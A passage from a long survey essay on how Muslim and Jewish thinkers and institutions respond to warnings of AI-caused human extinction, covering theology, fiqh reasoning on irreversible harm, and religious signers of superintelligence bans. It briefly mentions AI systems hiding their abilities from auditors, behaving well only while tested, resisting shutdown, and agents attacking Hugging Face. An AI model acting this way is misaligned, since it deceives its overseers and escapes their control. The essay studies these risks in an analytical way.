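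Moses burns the calf and scatters it in the sea (20:97). Chaudhary proposes a gentler remedy, which is that people and communities keep the right to refuse AI without suffering for it. He complains that its promoters treat its arrival as settled. This right would be worth having in schools and offices but, like the Haredi bans, it would not protect anyone from a dangerous system that others had built.

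### Designers who expect a successor

The harshest of these essays is Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, which a Moroccan-American professor emeritus wrote in or after July 2025. He believes scientists and technologists increasingly agree that humanity is "on the verge of extinction" and that artificial creatures will replace it. He quotes Elon Musk, who called humanity a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). He also quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who predicted that the human era would end soon after people created superhuman intelligence, and the physicist J. Doyne Farmer, who wrote that humans may be the first species to create its own successors.

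The professor traces this hope to medieval Christianity, following the historian David Noble. Benedictine monks began to treat practical work as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Later scientists wanted to improve on Adam, and eventually some wanted to leave the body behind. He calls this project "a grave form of disbelief". God could have made an immortal species, he argues, but chose to make Adam from clay and told the angels to bow to him. In his view, the machines that are supposed to replace Adam's descendants are like Satan, who refused to bow.

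Here the machine is the creature that refuses to bow, as in part of the Canadian editorial, but the professor puts more blame on the people who want it to win. Some such people exist, but he exaggerates when he calls their view a consensus. The scientists who signed the extinction statement want to prevent extinction, and Christiano called a takeover "a terrible situation". A Muslim who concluded that AI researchers were trying to abolish humanity would misunderstand the warning, which is mostly about an accident.

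The history also leaves out Muslim contributions. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Muslim mathematician, and the engineer al-Jazari designed mechanical musicians for a Muslim court around 1200. Even if Noble were completely right about the monks, that would not show whether a machine is dangerous. The professor is more persuasive when he criticises Muslim governments that invest in AI without asking what its designers hope for. He leaves the legal ruling to Muslim scholars and offers his own view only as an opinion.

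### A moral program and a soul that survives

In *Humanity and AI*, an article for the Ahmadiyya magazine Al Hakam, Sulaiman Manto (2024) takes the extinction warning seriously before moving to another subject. He cites the extinction statement and writes that a global utopia and human extinction are "equally possible". He seems to mean only that either could happen, since he gives no estimate and adds that nobody knows enough about systems that don't yet exist.

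Most of the article is about the soul. Manto imagines a meteor that destroys all life and technology, and asks whether an AI's soul would survive. He says it would not, because an AI depends on its hardware, whereas human souls live on and God judges them. The example also shows that his faith does not rule out human extinction, although his belief in the soul changes what extinction would mean for the dead.

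Manto also describes something close to the alignment problem. He writes that an AI without a disposition to do good "would not spare our lives, feelings or wellbeing" while it pursued its goals. He thinks programmers can solve this by building in moral limits, and that an AI with such limits follows its program. But developers instil values through training, and Hinton said in Toronto that a system that gives answers people like may still not have the goals its makers intended.

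The Iranian academic Saied Reza Ameli makes a similar assumption in *Quranic Strategies and Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, arguing that AI can do harm only if people stop paying attention to the ethics of its development. But people with good intentions could still make honest mistakes in training AI, which is also a problem with the Forward's hope for religious engineers.

Yasir Qadhi, an American imam and theologian, is the only prominent cleric in this group. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Harmful for the Future of Islam*, an undated talk from the time of GPT-4, he told a mosque audience that AI is not interested in ethics and might make rational choices that bring "types of destructions to human species". He called this "truly terrifying", attributed the concern to ethicists, and recalled reading an Isaac Asimov novel in which computers take over the world.

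He spent far more time on other problems: driverless cars that must choose whom to hit, drones that fire without a human decision, news feeds that manipulate opinion, and a chatbot he nicknamed "Mufti GPT". His house had been without electricity since six that morning, and he used this to show how quickly people come to depend on a technology. He also mentioned that he answers messages while his Tesla drives. He offered no solution beyond awareness and more research, and wondered whether a simpler life might be wiser.

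Early in the talk, Qadhi caught himself before saying that programmers "create" AI, on the grounds that only God is the Creator. He then spoke of possible destruction and gave no sign that he saw a conflict between the two ideas.

### What the oneness of God rules out

*Tawhid*, the oneness of God, means that God alone creates, has power that depends on nothing else, and deserves worship. The Canadian Muslim Journal draws the usual conclusion that an algorithm always remains a limited creature, subject to the laws God set. A creature subject to those laws can still be dangerous, as earthquakes and viruses are, and it doesn't need unlimited power to kill eight billion people.

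A better objection starts from the verse Chaudhary quotes. If God alone gives life and death, perhaps no machine could take life on that scale. A very similar issue arises in Qur'an 2:258, where Abraham tells a king that his Lord gives life and causes death, and the king replies that he does too. Early commentators explain that the king killed one prisoner and released another. Abraham does not deny that the king can kill. He says that God brings the sun from the east and challenges the king to bring it from the west, and the king has no answer.

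None of these writers applies the story to AI, but it is directly relevant to the question of power. The king can have a man put to death, but this doesn't make him God's rival. A machine that killed everyone would likewise have done nothing that only God can do, and it still couldn't move the sun. *Tawhid* therefore rules out worshipping a superintelligence and the idea that one could defeat God, but it doesn't rule out extinction.

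The main schools of Islamic theology disagree about how God acts in the world, but their accounts of his action don't by themselves rule out human extinction. Many Sunni theologians have held that God directly causes every event, which would include extinction. The rationalist Mu'tazilites held that people produce their own actions and that God leaves them free so that he can judge them justly. On their view, God has a reason not to stop people from doing terrible things. A believer in either tradition could still expect God to prevent extinction, but would need to base that expectation on a promise or a prophecy.

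Someone might also argue that engineers can't bring the end of the world forward if God has already set its date. Olaniyi, the engineering graduate who quoted the command not to "cast yourselves into ruin", first quotes a verse in which God creates the heavens and the earth "for a fixed term" (30:9 in the Ahmadiyya numbering, 30:8 in most editions).

Muslim theologians debated the same puzzle about murder. Sunni theologians generally held that a murdered man dies at the time God appointed for him, while some Mu'tazilites thought the killer had cut his life short. Both sides agreed that the murderer is guilty. By the same reasoning, a reckless company would still be guilty even if humanity had a fixed term, and since nobody knows the term, nobody can use it to show that the danger is small. Olaniyi was therefore right to put the warning next to the idea of a fixed term.

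According to Qur'an 2:251, the earth would fall into ruin if God did not hold some people back by means of others. The statement follows David's victory over Goliath, and applying it to AI is again an inference. A Muslim who trusted God and also wanted inspectors in the laboratories could cite the verse, because the inspectors could be the means God uses.

### Stewardship and a new creation

The Qur'an calls humanity God's steward on earth (2:30), a role that might give God a reason to keep people alive. *Answering Divine Love* (2023), an article in the philosophy journal Sophia, questions how secure that role is. It starts from the angels' question of why God would create people when he already has perfect worshippers. Older Sunni commentators answered that people have knowledge the angels lack and that God made people his stewards. The article calls both answers "brittle" because a superintelligence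 could exceed people in intelligence and power, which would remove both distinctions.

The abstract does not mention extinction, but losing the stewardship of the earth to a machine is close to what Christiano means by a takeover. The article's stronger answer draws on the mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī (d. 1240). It suggests that people are special because they can respond fully to God's love, partly through their fragility. On this view, superintelligence already responds in part, but would have to become more fragile to respond as well as people do. This is a better defence of human worth than the Canadian editors offer, because no advance in computing would weaken it.

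In *The Bezels of Wisdom*, Ibn al-ʿArabī also compares the perfect human being to the seal on a king's treasury. He writes that God preserves the world while that human being is in it, and that when the seal is broken, everything passes to the next life. On this view, machines could not inherit the earth because the world would not outlast humanity, but humanity's survival is not guaranteed.

A writer in Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* also starts from stewardship but denies that the danger is AI overthrowing humanity. The writer worries that people will hand decisions to machines and stop feeling responsible for those decisions. The second danger could lead to the first, because a system needs access to do serious harm, and people who no longer feel responsible are more likely to grant it.

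Two verses of the Qur'an, 14:19 and 35:16, bear directly on replacement. According to both, God could remove people if he willed and bring "a new creation", and a short Arabic gloss on 35:16 in Hadith Unlocked adds "in your place". Neither verse appears in the Canadian editorial, Chaudhary's essay, Manto's article or Qadhi's talk. The As-Sahifa essay also omits them, which is more surprising because its whole subject is a new species replacing Adam's descendants, and the professor could have used the verses to argue that only God has the right to make that exchange. Preachers may have made the connection elsewhere, particularly in Arabic or Urdu.

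The verses would not support a prediction that machines will replace people. Islamweb's *Meaning of 'creation' in verse 14:19*, a fatwa unrelated to AI, says the usual explanation is that God could have replaced the people alive at the time with others, just as he had raised those people from the descendants of an earlier nation (6:133). The other possible meaning it gives is that God could destroy people and then resurrect them.

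But the verses make it hard to argue that God must preserve humanity because he needs it. According to 35:15, people need God and God needs nothing. A Muslim who expects humanity to survive until Jesus returns can accept this, since that expectation rests on what God has foretold, not on a limit to what he could do or allow.

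## Statements by Islamic institutions on AI and the future of humanity

When Islamic institutions call AI a danger to humanity, they usually mean that it could weaken people's minds and morals, or let a few companies and states control everyone else. None of the statements compared below mentions human extinction, but some rely on rules of Islamic law that a jurist could apply to it.

### The Grand Imam's warning

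Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, warned that using AI without ethical controls threatens the future of humanity, according to a 28 June 2026 headline in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026). That day he received Amina Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general of the United Nations. The UN had chosen al-Azhar, which has taught Islam in Cairo for more than a thousand years, as the place to launch an initiative on AI and sustainable development.

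The Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al Khaleej (2026) quoted him at greater length. He feared that AI would empty minds of their ability to think and create, and would weaken people instead of raising them up. He thought this threatened "the future of humanity as a whole", though the people he described go on living in a diminished state. The Arabic word he used, *insaniyya*, can mean either humankind or humane qualities, but "as a whole" shows he meant humankind.

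Al-Tayeb also asked what would become of humanity if a small group owned the technology and controlled the fate of whole peoples. This scenario is closer to the AI scientists' concerns, because a tyranny equipped with advanced AI might be impossible to overthrow. It still differs from humanity losing control of AI, because some people would remain in charge.

He said that the world should worry less about how far AI will develop than about who will control its development, what values will guide them, and who will be responsible. These are the right questions for a regulator, but they presuppose that somebody will be able to control the most advanced systems, which scientists such as Hinton doubt. How far AI develops also matters, because a badly governed superintelligence would be much more dangerous than a badly governed chatbot.

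### The Muslim Council of Elders

Al-Tayeb also chairs the Muslim Council of Elders, an Abu Dhabi-based body of Muslim scholars. In its account of the Cairo meeting, the Muslim Council of Elders (2026) reported his view that no scientific advance can truly benefit humanity if it is detached from human values.

In July 2026 the Council and the ethics foundation Globethics held a session in Geneva at AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), it was the first in the summit's history to bring religious leaders and technology executives together. The newspaper quotes five speakers, none of them an Islamic scholar. Chinmay Pandya, an Indian university leader active in interfaith work, came closest to discussing control over AI, saying that decisions about human dignity, freedom and moral responsibility must remain with people.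 The participants called for a worldwide partnership of governments, companies and religious leaders, but the article mentions nothing they wanted to forbid.

In October, the Council called for religious leaders to have a larger role in shaping global policy on future challenges, especially AI and climate change. Its planning director, Mohamed Bahr, was attending a law and religion symposium at Brigham Young University in Utah, four weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In Al Bayan's report, Bahr speaks mostly about respect between people of different faiths. He says that religions can help solve shared problems such as the ethics of technology, but he does not say what the solutions should be.

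A joint project with the Vatican may produce a more detailed text, which could address loss of control more fully than a speech to visiting officials allows. The Muslim Council of Elders' *The Grand Imam unveils a forthcoming global document on AI ethics* (2025) reports that al-Tayeb said he had begun the document with Pope Francis. It was nearly complete when the Pope died, according to an interview in National Catholic Register's *Will There Be a Joint Catholic–Muslim Document on AI?*. Ahram Online's *World silence on Gaza a 'betrayal of human conscience'* reports that al-Tayeb later told a summit in Rome that al-Azhar, the Vatican and the Council were working on a "Global Charter on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence".

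### Fatwa councils and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has more legal standing than a conference. It is the jurists' council of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which has 57 member states (*fiqh* means Islamic jurisprudence). It met in Doha in May 2025 and ruled on AI in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

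- its purpose, funding and results must be lawful
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm
- it must not insult religions
- it must protect information, rights and freedoms
- it must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation
- people must use it honestly and openly, with proper documentation

A system known to endanger everyone would fail the second and fifth conditions. But experts disagree about whether any company is building such a system, and the Academy did not specify how likely a harm must be before it counts. Because projects are permitted by default, the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to stop one.

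The Academy also recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality. This is relevant to safety because a company whose product had legal personality might try to blame the product for the damage it caused.

Other senior figures have asked for ethical rules without specifying them. In October 2025 Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, chairman of the UAE Council for Fatwa, called for religious leaders, scientists and policymakers to draw up a framework together, according to Gulf Today's *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence* (2025). Mohammed al-Issa, head of the Muslim World League, made a similar appeal at a large conference in Fez, Morocco, according to Madhyamam's *Muslim World League chief calls for global AI ethics framework*.

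The Fez participants were more specific in their closing statement. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the dangers they named were biased algorithms, cyberattacks, disinformation, hate speech, and technology that gives some countries power over others. They also wanted ways to evaluate, audit and monitor AI systems. Audits could help prevent loss of control, but only if the auditors test for it. An auditor looking for biased hiring decisions, for example, would not notice that a model was hiding its abilities.

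Egypt's fatwa authorities have concentrated on AI's place in religious guidance. Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad opened a conference in Cairo on "the competent mufti in the age of artificial intelligence", where he gave the speech published as *Egypt's Grand Mufti Urges Global Conscience to End Bloodshed in Gaza*. Egypt has unveiled a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence", described in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*. In July 2026, Akhbar el-Yom quoted the Grand Mufti as calling AI an aid that does not do away with the human role. On 1 December, the head of the country's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said that AI tools are not an accredited religious authority, according to Shorouk. Fatwa boards had taken the same position in November at an Istanbul meeting of the Diyanet, Turkey's state religious directorate.

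At a summit of religious leaders from the BRICS countries in Brazil, Ibrahim Negm, senior adviser to Egypt's Grand Mufti, called for strong ethical frameworks so that AI serves humanity. *Senior Advisor to Egypt's Grand Mufti Urges Ethical AI and Religious Values*, published by Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, reports this appeal alongside his warnings about war, hate speech and extremism.

Muftis naturally begin with fatwas, because they know more about fatwas than about machine learning. They also have their own authority to protect, since Muslims who accept a chatbot's rulings have less reason to ask a mufti.

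### Yaqeen's method for weighing benefit and harm

The Yaqeen Institute has published a much fuller treatment, *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), which presents a legal method called *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing. Among the writers, Mohamed AbuTaleb, a former imam, has a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT, Kenan Alkiek studies reasoning and reliability in language models, and Mohammed Ansari has a doctorate in computer science with a specialisation in AI. Kalman's suggestion that religious leaders don't understand the technology therefore does not fit this group. A fourth member, Umer Khan, belongs to the Fiqh Council of North America. Yaqeen attaches a disclaimer that the views are the writers' own, so the paper is not an official ruling.

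Some choices are between two good things, such as when a school can afford either AI tutoring or AI tools for preserving Arabic. Others are between two harms. A government that bans facial recognition may find fewer missing children, while one that allows it risks the kind of surveillance China uses against Uyghur Muslims. Most often, one technology does both good and harm. The model for this is Qur'an 2:219, in which wine and gambling have some benefit but their sin is greater.

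AbuTaleb and colleagues set five conditions for doing this properly:

1. Identify which purposes of Islamic law are at stake. The classical five are the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property.
2. Check whether the technology really fits an existing legal category, such as a tool.
3. Learn how it works and what it does to people.
4. Consider where it will lead, including harms that are neither immediate nor certain.
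5. Rank the problems by how many people they affect, how severe and how certain they are, and whether alternatives exist.

The paper applies its method to AI-made fatwas. The benefit is considerable because the world's 1.9 billion Muslims have too few scholars, and some people would have no guidance without a chatbot. However, models still misapply real citations, though they now rarely invent them, and they cannot judge what a particular questioner needs. The paper concludes that AI must not issue fatwas on its own, but may help scholars search texts and may teach settled rules with clear disclaimers.

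The group would keep this ban even if developers could prevent major errors, because it fears that people would get used to instant answers and slowly stop seeking out living scholars. It is therefore willing to forbid a useful technology now to prevent a harm that might develop over many years.

The paper does not discuss human extinction, superintelligence or the end times. The closest it comes is a passage on future dangers, which include autonomous weapons and the spread of "unsafe or poorly aligned systems" that criminals could misuse. The sceptics it describes worry about inequality, misinformation and surveillance. AbuTaleb and colleagues do follow the safety debate, since they cite Anthropic's retreat from unilateral safety commitments in early 2026 as an example of how competition discourages restraint.

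Their account of responsibility would need revising if the extinction warnings are right. Under the second condition, they ask how autonomous a system is, whether its behaviour changes as it learns, and whether it could do things its programmers never foresaw. But in discussing legal liability, they treat AI as a tool that developers can constrain. They say that harm comes mostly from companies releasing immature systems for profit, "rather than from an inherent inability to constrain the system". That is often true of today's products, but the extinction warnings are about systems that even careful developers could not constrain.

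Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. The paper cites a hadith that holds an unqualified person who practises medicine liable for injuring a patient. The comparison suits developers who cannot yet show that their systems are safe, but a patient or the patient's heirs can claim compensation, while extinction would leave nobody to claim it.

AbuTaleb and colleagues want to reduce both exaggerated fear and misplaced trust. They tell a story about King Abdulaziz of Saudi Arabia, whose religious scholars suspected that radio was sorcery. He helped persuade them otherwise by having reciters in Mecca read the Qur'an over the air while the scholars listened in Riyadh, more than 500 miles away. A demonstration could settle that question because a radio works the same way from one day to the next. It would be much less reassuring about an AI system, which might behave well during a test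 and differently afterwards.

### Yaqeen's rules for its own use of AI

*How Yaqeen Institute Approaches AI* (AbuTaleb, Aboussad and Alkiek, 2025) sets out the institute's policy on its own use of AI. It describes a search assistant named AQSA that answers from the institute's own research and does not issue rulings. Scholars check every publication, and the institute does not make deepfakes of living people. The policy also gives an example of what a machine would miss. Two men asked Ibn Abbas, a companion of Muhammad, whether God would forgive someone who killed a believer. He said no to the man he suspected of planning a murder, and yes to the man who had already killed and wanted to repent.

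The policy lists risks that include lost privacy, false statements about Islam, copyright problems, energy use and weaker scholarship. The policy also condemns the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. It does not list catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising because it covers editing, search and video production.

As part of the policy, Yaqeen has begun auditing its digital suppliers for complicity in what it calls the genocide in Gaza, and has stopped using two platforms. It therefore accepts that a customer should care what else a supplier does. It could apply the same principle when deciding whether to buy from a company whose own staff think its research might kill everyone.

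### The statements compared

| Body | Date | Danger named | Extinction mentioned | End times mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy | May 2025 | Threats to security, rights and religion | No | No |
| Yaqeen Institute, policy on its own use | December 2025 | Errors about Islam, lost privacy, weaker scholarship, targeting in Gaza | No | No |
| Yaqeen Institute, ethics paper | June 2026 | False religious guidance, bias, concentrated power, autonomous weapons | No | No |
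| Grand Imam of al-Azhar | June 2026 | Weakened minds, eroded values, control by a few | Not in press report | Not in press report |
| Muslim Council of Elders, Geneva session | July 2026 | No specific danger reported | Not in press report | Not in press report |
| Muslim Council of Elders, Utah symposium | October 2026 | AI as a future challenge, beside climate change | Not in press report | Not in press report |
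| Fez conference | Undated | Bias, cyberattacks, disinformation, dependence on a few | Not in press report | Not in press report |

The table does not cover the Diyanet, the fatwa councils of Indonesia and Malaysia, or the Shia seminaries of Qom and Najaf, so it does not show their views on extinction. Al-Tayeb or Bahr may also have said more than the newspapers printed.

### How Islamic law could deal with an uncertain, irreversible harm

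The Yaqeen paper's fourth condition includes *sadd al-dhara'i* (blocking the means to harm), a rule that forbids something otherwise lawful because of what it leads to. The classic example is Qur'an 6:108, which forbids Muslims to insult other people's idols in case the worshippers insult God in return. Abdelnour, who teaches theology at al-Azhar University, also recommends the rule for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025). He contrasts al-Khwarizmi, whose mathematics served the fair division of inheritances, with Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb and was horrified by the result.

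Neither Abdelnour nor the Yaqeen group applies the rule to extinction, and the Yaqeen group warns non-specialists against drawing rulings from its method alone. The following illustrates the reasoning and is not a ruling.

Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist from Granada whom the Yaqeen paper cites on consequences, sorted acts by how likely they are to cause harm. He prohibited digging a well just behind a door in the dark, because whoever comes in will fall, but allowed digging one where people hardly ever fall. Selling weapons to an enemy in wartime will probably lead to harm, so he treated it much like digging the well behind the door. Jurists disagreed about acts that lead to harm often but not in most cases, such as certain credit sales that can disguise interest.

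Jurists who considered only likelihood would disagree as the forecasters do. Christiano's "coin flip" for a takeover resembles the weapons sale, Hinton's 10% is closer to the disputed credit sales, and the sceptics' 0.12% looks like the well that hardly anyone falls into. The comparison is rough because people dig wells and sell goods often enough to measure how frequently harm results, whereas humanity could lose control of a superintelligence only once.

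But the size of the harm should count too, and a well kills one person. Extinction would destroy all five things the law exists to protect, since religion, intellect, lineage and property all need living people. A jurist could reasonably demand much stronger evidence of safety from someone building a superintelligence than from someone digging a well. The Yaqeen group's ruling on fatwas supports this, because if a gradual loss of contact with scholars is serious enough to block in advance, a credible risk of losing every scholar and student should be too.

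A jurist might object that under Islamic law doubt does not overturn what is established, so AI is permissible until someone proves otherwise. Al-Ghazali, the eleventh-century theologian, seems to support this. He considered a case in which an enemy army shelters behind Muslim captives and will kill all the Muslims, captives included, unless the other Muslims shoot. He allowed them to shoot despite the captives, but only because the danger was certain, threatened the whole community and left no other way to survive. By that standard, a 10% risk would not be enough to prohibit AI.

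Al-Ghazali needed certainty, however, because he was permitting the killing of innocent people. Delaying an AI project kills nobody directly, so it should need much less justification. Patients may still die waiting for a cure that a superintelligence would have found. Those deaths are harms too, so the matter is not fully settled by the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefits, which AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite. But survivors could find the cure later, and under the fifth condition, jurists should look for alternatives, such as narrower medical systems that nobody expects to escape.

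The rule could also be used too freely. Someone can imagine a disaster following from almost any invention, and Kadous complained that Muslim scholars had already lost time by opposing the printing press. The Yaqeen paper limits this overuse with a test: "Where harm is credible and far-reaching, restraint is a necessity". Extinction is clearly far-reaching, so the argument would be about whether the harm is credible. Islamic judges have long relied on physicians to assess how serious an injury is, and on builders to do the same for a crack in a wall. A council considering superintelligence would have to question AI scientists and decide what to do when they disagree.

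A jurist who expects humanity to survive until Jesus returns could still apply the rule, since the prophecies do not exclude a disaster that kills most people.

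## Calls to halt or regulate superintelligence

Seven rabbis have endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence, in a list that gives their names and positions but not their reasons. Muslim clergy are harder to find among the signers of such calls. The clearest Muslim demand is an unsigned editorial in the Canadian Muslim Journal that supports international limits on superintelligence. Most other Muslim and Jewish figures who have made demands ask for human control over AI or a say in its design, rather than a halt to its development.

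### The rabbis who signed

The Future of Life Institute announced that the Superintelligence Statement passed 15,000 signatures on its first day. The count on the statement's page later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The religious leaders whom Hardin names in the institute's press release are all Christian: the evangelicals Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Hardin also quotes Yuval Noah Harari, a secular Israeli historian who thinks superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization". The press release names only a few of the best-known signers, so imams and rabbis could easily be among the rest.

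The seven rabbis endorsed a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand for a prohibition. It also calls for a working off-switch on every powerful system, and for a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without people or resist shutdown. The rabbis are:

- Geoff Mitelman, of Sinai and Synapses, which works on Judaism and science
- Daniel Levin, senior rabbi of Temple Beth El of Boca Raton
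- Josh Feigelson, president of the Institute for Jewish Spirituality
- Neal Gold, founder of A Tree with Roots
- David Nesson, rabbi emeritus of the Morristown Jewish Center
- Jeffrey Clopper, of Temple Beth El
- Clayton Oppenheimer, who gives his affiliation as HUC, the usual abbreviation for the Reform seminary Hebrew Union College

Gold's organisation also signed, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and a Buddhist group, but no Islamic council, rabbinical association or synagogue movement did. Nobody on the list uses the title of imam, though some of the other signers may well be Muslim, since most give only a name and a job.

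The declaration covers child safety, monopolies, jobs and privacy as well as superintelligence, but it does not mention extinction. A rabbi who worries mainly about teenagers and chatbots would have good reason to sign it. The seven rabbis' signatures therefore show support for a ban, but not that any of them expects AI to kill everyone.

David Zvi Kalman also signed, although the declaration rules out legal personhood for AI and he has suggested some degree of personhood for humanlike machines. The declaration also asks developers not to build systems that would deserve personhood, and someone who thinks a humanlike machine could have a claim on people has a strong reason to support that request.

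### The Future of Life Institute's search for religious voices

The Future of Life Institute has been looking for religious allies since at least 2024. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* gives the reason: about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, but few of the people planning the future of AI consider their beliefs. In July 2024 the institute helped run a workshop in Cambridge for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers. That November it co-organised a three-day meeting in Abuja between the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella body for Nigerian Muslims. The leaders there agreed that clergy should help steer AI in Nigeria, including through education and governance.

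The Future of Life Institute also planned to spend up to $1.5 million on grants of $30,000 to $300,000, according to its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. Of the 16 winning projects it lists, 11 are Christian. One is a Reform Jewish project that will teach rabbis about AI and look for opportunities for political education. In the two Islamic projects, a group in Pakistan will give ethical guidance on AI, and scholars from across the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration of Islamic principles for it. Another project will work with Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa, and the last is Hindu.

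A separate grant from the institute supports a programme to prepare imams and pastors to speak about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the programme in *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. The teaching materials, published on AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, include a five-unit handbook for Muslim communities, with a guide and slides for session leaders. There is a Christian version but no Jewish one.

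This money will affect what future researchers find. The institute requires applicants to name moral "red lines". It leaves the choice to them, but its two examples are an evangelical letter against uncontrollable "smarter-than-human machines" and an appeal to the Pope that included a ban on superintelligence. It also suggests that applicants consider how believers should respond to loss of control and "even our potential extinction". A Muslim scholar who thought the warnings were hype would be less likely to apply. If the declaration from the Middle East and North Africa includes a red line against superintelligence, it will be good evidence of its writers' beliefs but weak evidence that Muslim scholars in general had reached the same view unprompted.

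An invitation does not dictate the answer, however. The institute published essays by Kalman and by Yaqub Chaudhary, and neither discussed extinction.

The institute probably has the most influence over who speaks publicly about the issue. At the Muslim Council of Elders' session in Geneva, Chinmay Pandya called for human control over important decisions. Ten months earlier, he had hosted a conference in India with the institute's help. A "Rabbi's Corner" column in the Arizona Jewish Post took its extinction warning from the institute, quoting the prediction that AI "could eradicate poverty or war; it could also eradicate us". The columnist replied with Genesis 2:15, in which God puts Adam in the garden to till and tend it, and concluded that people have a special ability to steward this technology. An imam who has the same worry but no link to a campaign might tell his congregation and leave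 no record.

### Hollander's case for a Jewish campaign

On 13 November 2026, the news site eJewishPhilanthropy published the most direct Jewish argument for political action on AI safety, by Rabbi Max Hollander. Hollander observes that Jewish classes and sermons about AI mostly discuss what it means to be human, or how schools and institutions can use the technology. He considers these discussions worthwhile, but thinks recent events require Jews to also ask what responsibility they have for making AI safe and what they can do about it.

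He begins with harm to users, mentioning children who turned to chatbots for mental health support and died by suicide, and companion programs that weaken people's social skills. He also says an MIT study found that heavy use of AI harms thinking, but this overstates the findings. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and asked journalists not to describe the result as harm.

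Hollander's main evidence about human control of AI is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he says increased concern about the alignment problem. He also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants legislation to slow AI development. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whom Hollander calls "two Jews leading the AI frontier", have asked governments to respond to the danger of AI escaping human control.

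Amodei made his appeal to the UN Security Council in September. Hollander reports that Amodei described people using AI to make biological weapons or carry out complex cyberattacks, and a loss of control that could damage infrastructure and threaten national security. Hollander adds that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, makes these problems worse. The scenarios Hollander reports are disasters short of extinction, and his argument does not depend on anything more extreme.

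Hollander argues mainly from Jewish history. Jews have organised for human rights, civil rights, reproductive rights and action on climate change, and he thinks AI safety belongs with these causes because it affects all of humanity. He complains that the Jewish community has not responded adequately on regulation, and wants Jews to "seriously explore and advocate for" what it will take to protect people.

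Climate change is the best of his comparisons. It too is a global danger that people must judge largely from what scientists tell them, and rival countries each have a reason to wait for the others to act. Civil rights campaigners had an easier task in one respect, because they could point to the segregation laws they wanted to abolish. Supporters of AI safety still disagree about whether to ask for testing, licences or a ban, and they cannot learn from the history of Jewish activism which would work.

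The argument will also persuade some Jews more than others. Hollander's list describes liberal Jewish activism, and many Orthodox Jews opposed parts of it, especially on abortion. Haredi rabbis have their own case against AI, and Byron thinks they and the secular left agree that it threatens "the entire social fabric". But the Haredi bans restrict what followers use, whereas Hollander wants rules for the companies. Such rules could also protect people who took the advice in Hollander's essay on the Tower of Babel and walked away from AI.

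Before Hollander, Mosaic's *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024), a reply to Moshe Koppel's essay, had also criticized the Jewish discussion. It objected that Jews kept publishing first reactions to ChatGPT without reading one another, and noted that Rabbi Norman Lamm and Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and pioneering computer scientist, had written about artificial life decades earlier. This was a complaint about scholarship, unlike Hollander's, which better scholarship would not have resolved.

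### What a small religious community can demand

Some Jewish leaders would rather adopt AI than resist it. Goldschmidt quotes Jacob J. Schacter's advice to embrace steel instead of rejecting it "because it can be beaten into swords", and thinks Jews should benefit from AI as they did from printing. This is a good argument against a general ban on AI but a weaker one against the Superintelligence Statement. The Statement would leave most AI alone and stop only superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to control.

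Schacter also objected that humanity has never refrained from creating something within its power. Mitch Marcus's memory of 1975 suggests that people can at least wait. He recalls hearing that biologists had agreed to stop some gene-splicing experiments until they could guarantee "with very high probability" that no pathogen created by mistake would survive in the wild. The pause had actually begun in 1974, and the 1975 conference agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The ban in the Superintelligence Statement is also conditional, but the biologists had an advantage over AI researchers because they knew how to keep a microbe in a sealed laboratory.

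In a J. Weekly essay published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where governments showed little interest in slowing down, Kalman wrote that Jews must do something, even those who don't believe that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence. But he did not expect passages of the Talmud to influence a global industry that hardly listens to secular arguments. Policy experts can write rules for a value only after somebody has stated it, and he thought the real strength of religious groups was that their members can work out together what a just society would look like and then say which technologies they want.

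Kalman's argument fits the Superintelligence Statement well, although he wrote before it appeared. The statement sets two conditions, scientific agreement and strong public support. Synagogues and mosques have little to add to scientific agreement, but religious communities are a large part of the public and can give or withhold support without understanding how a neural network works.

### The April 2026 meetings with AI companies

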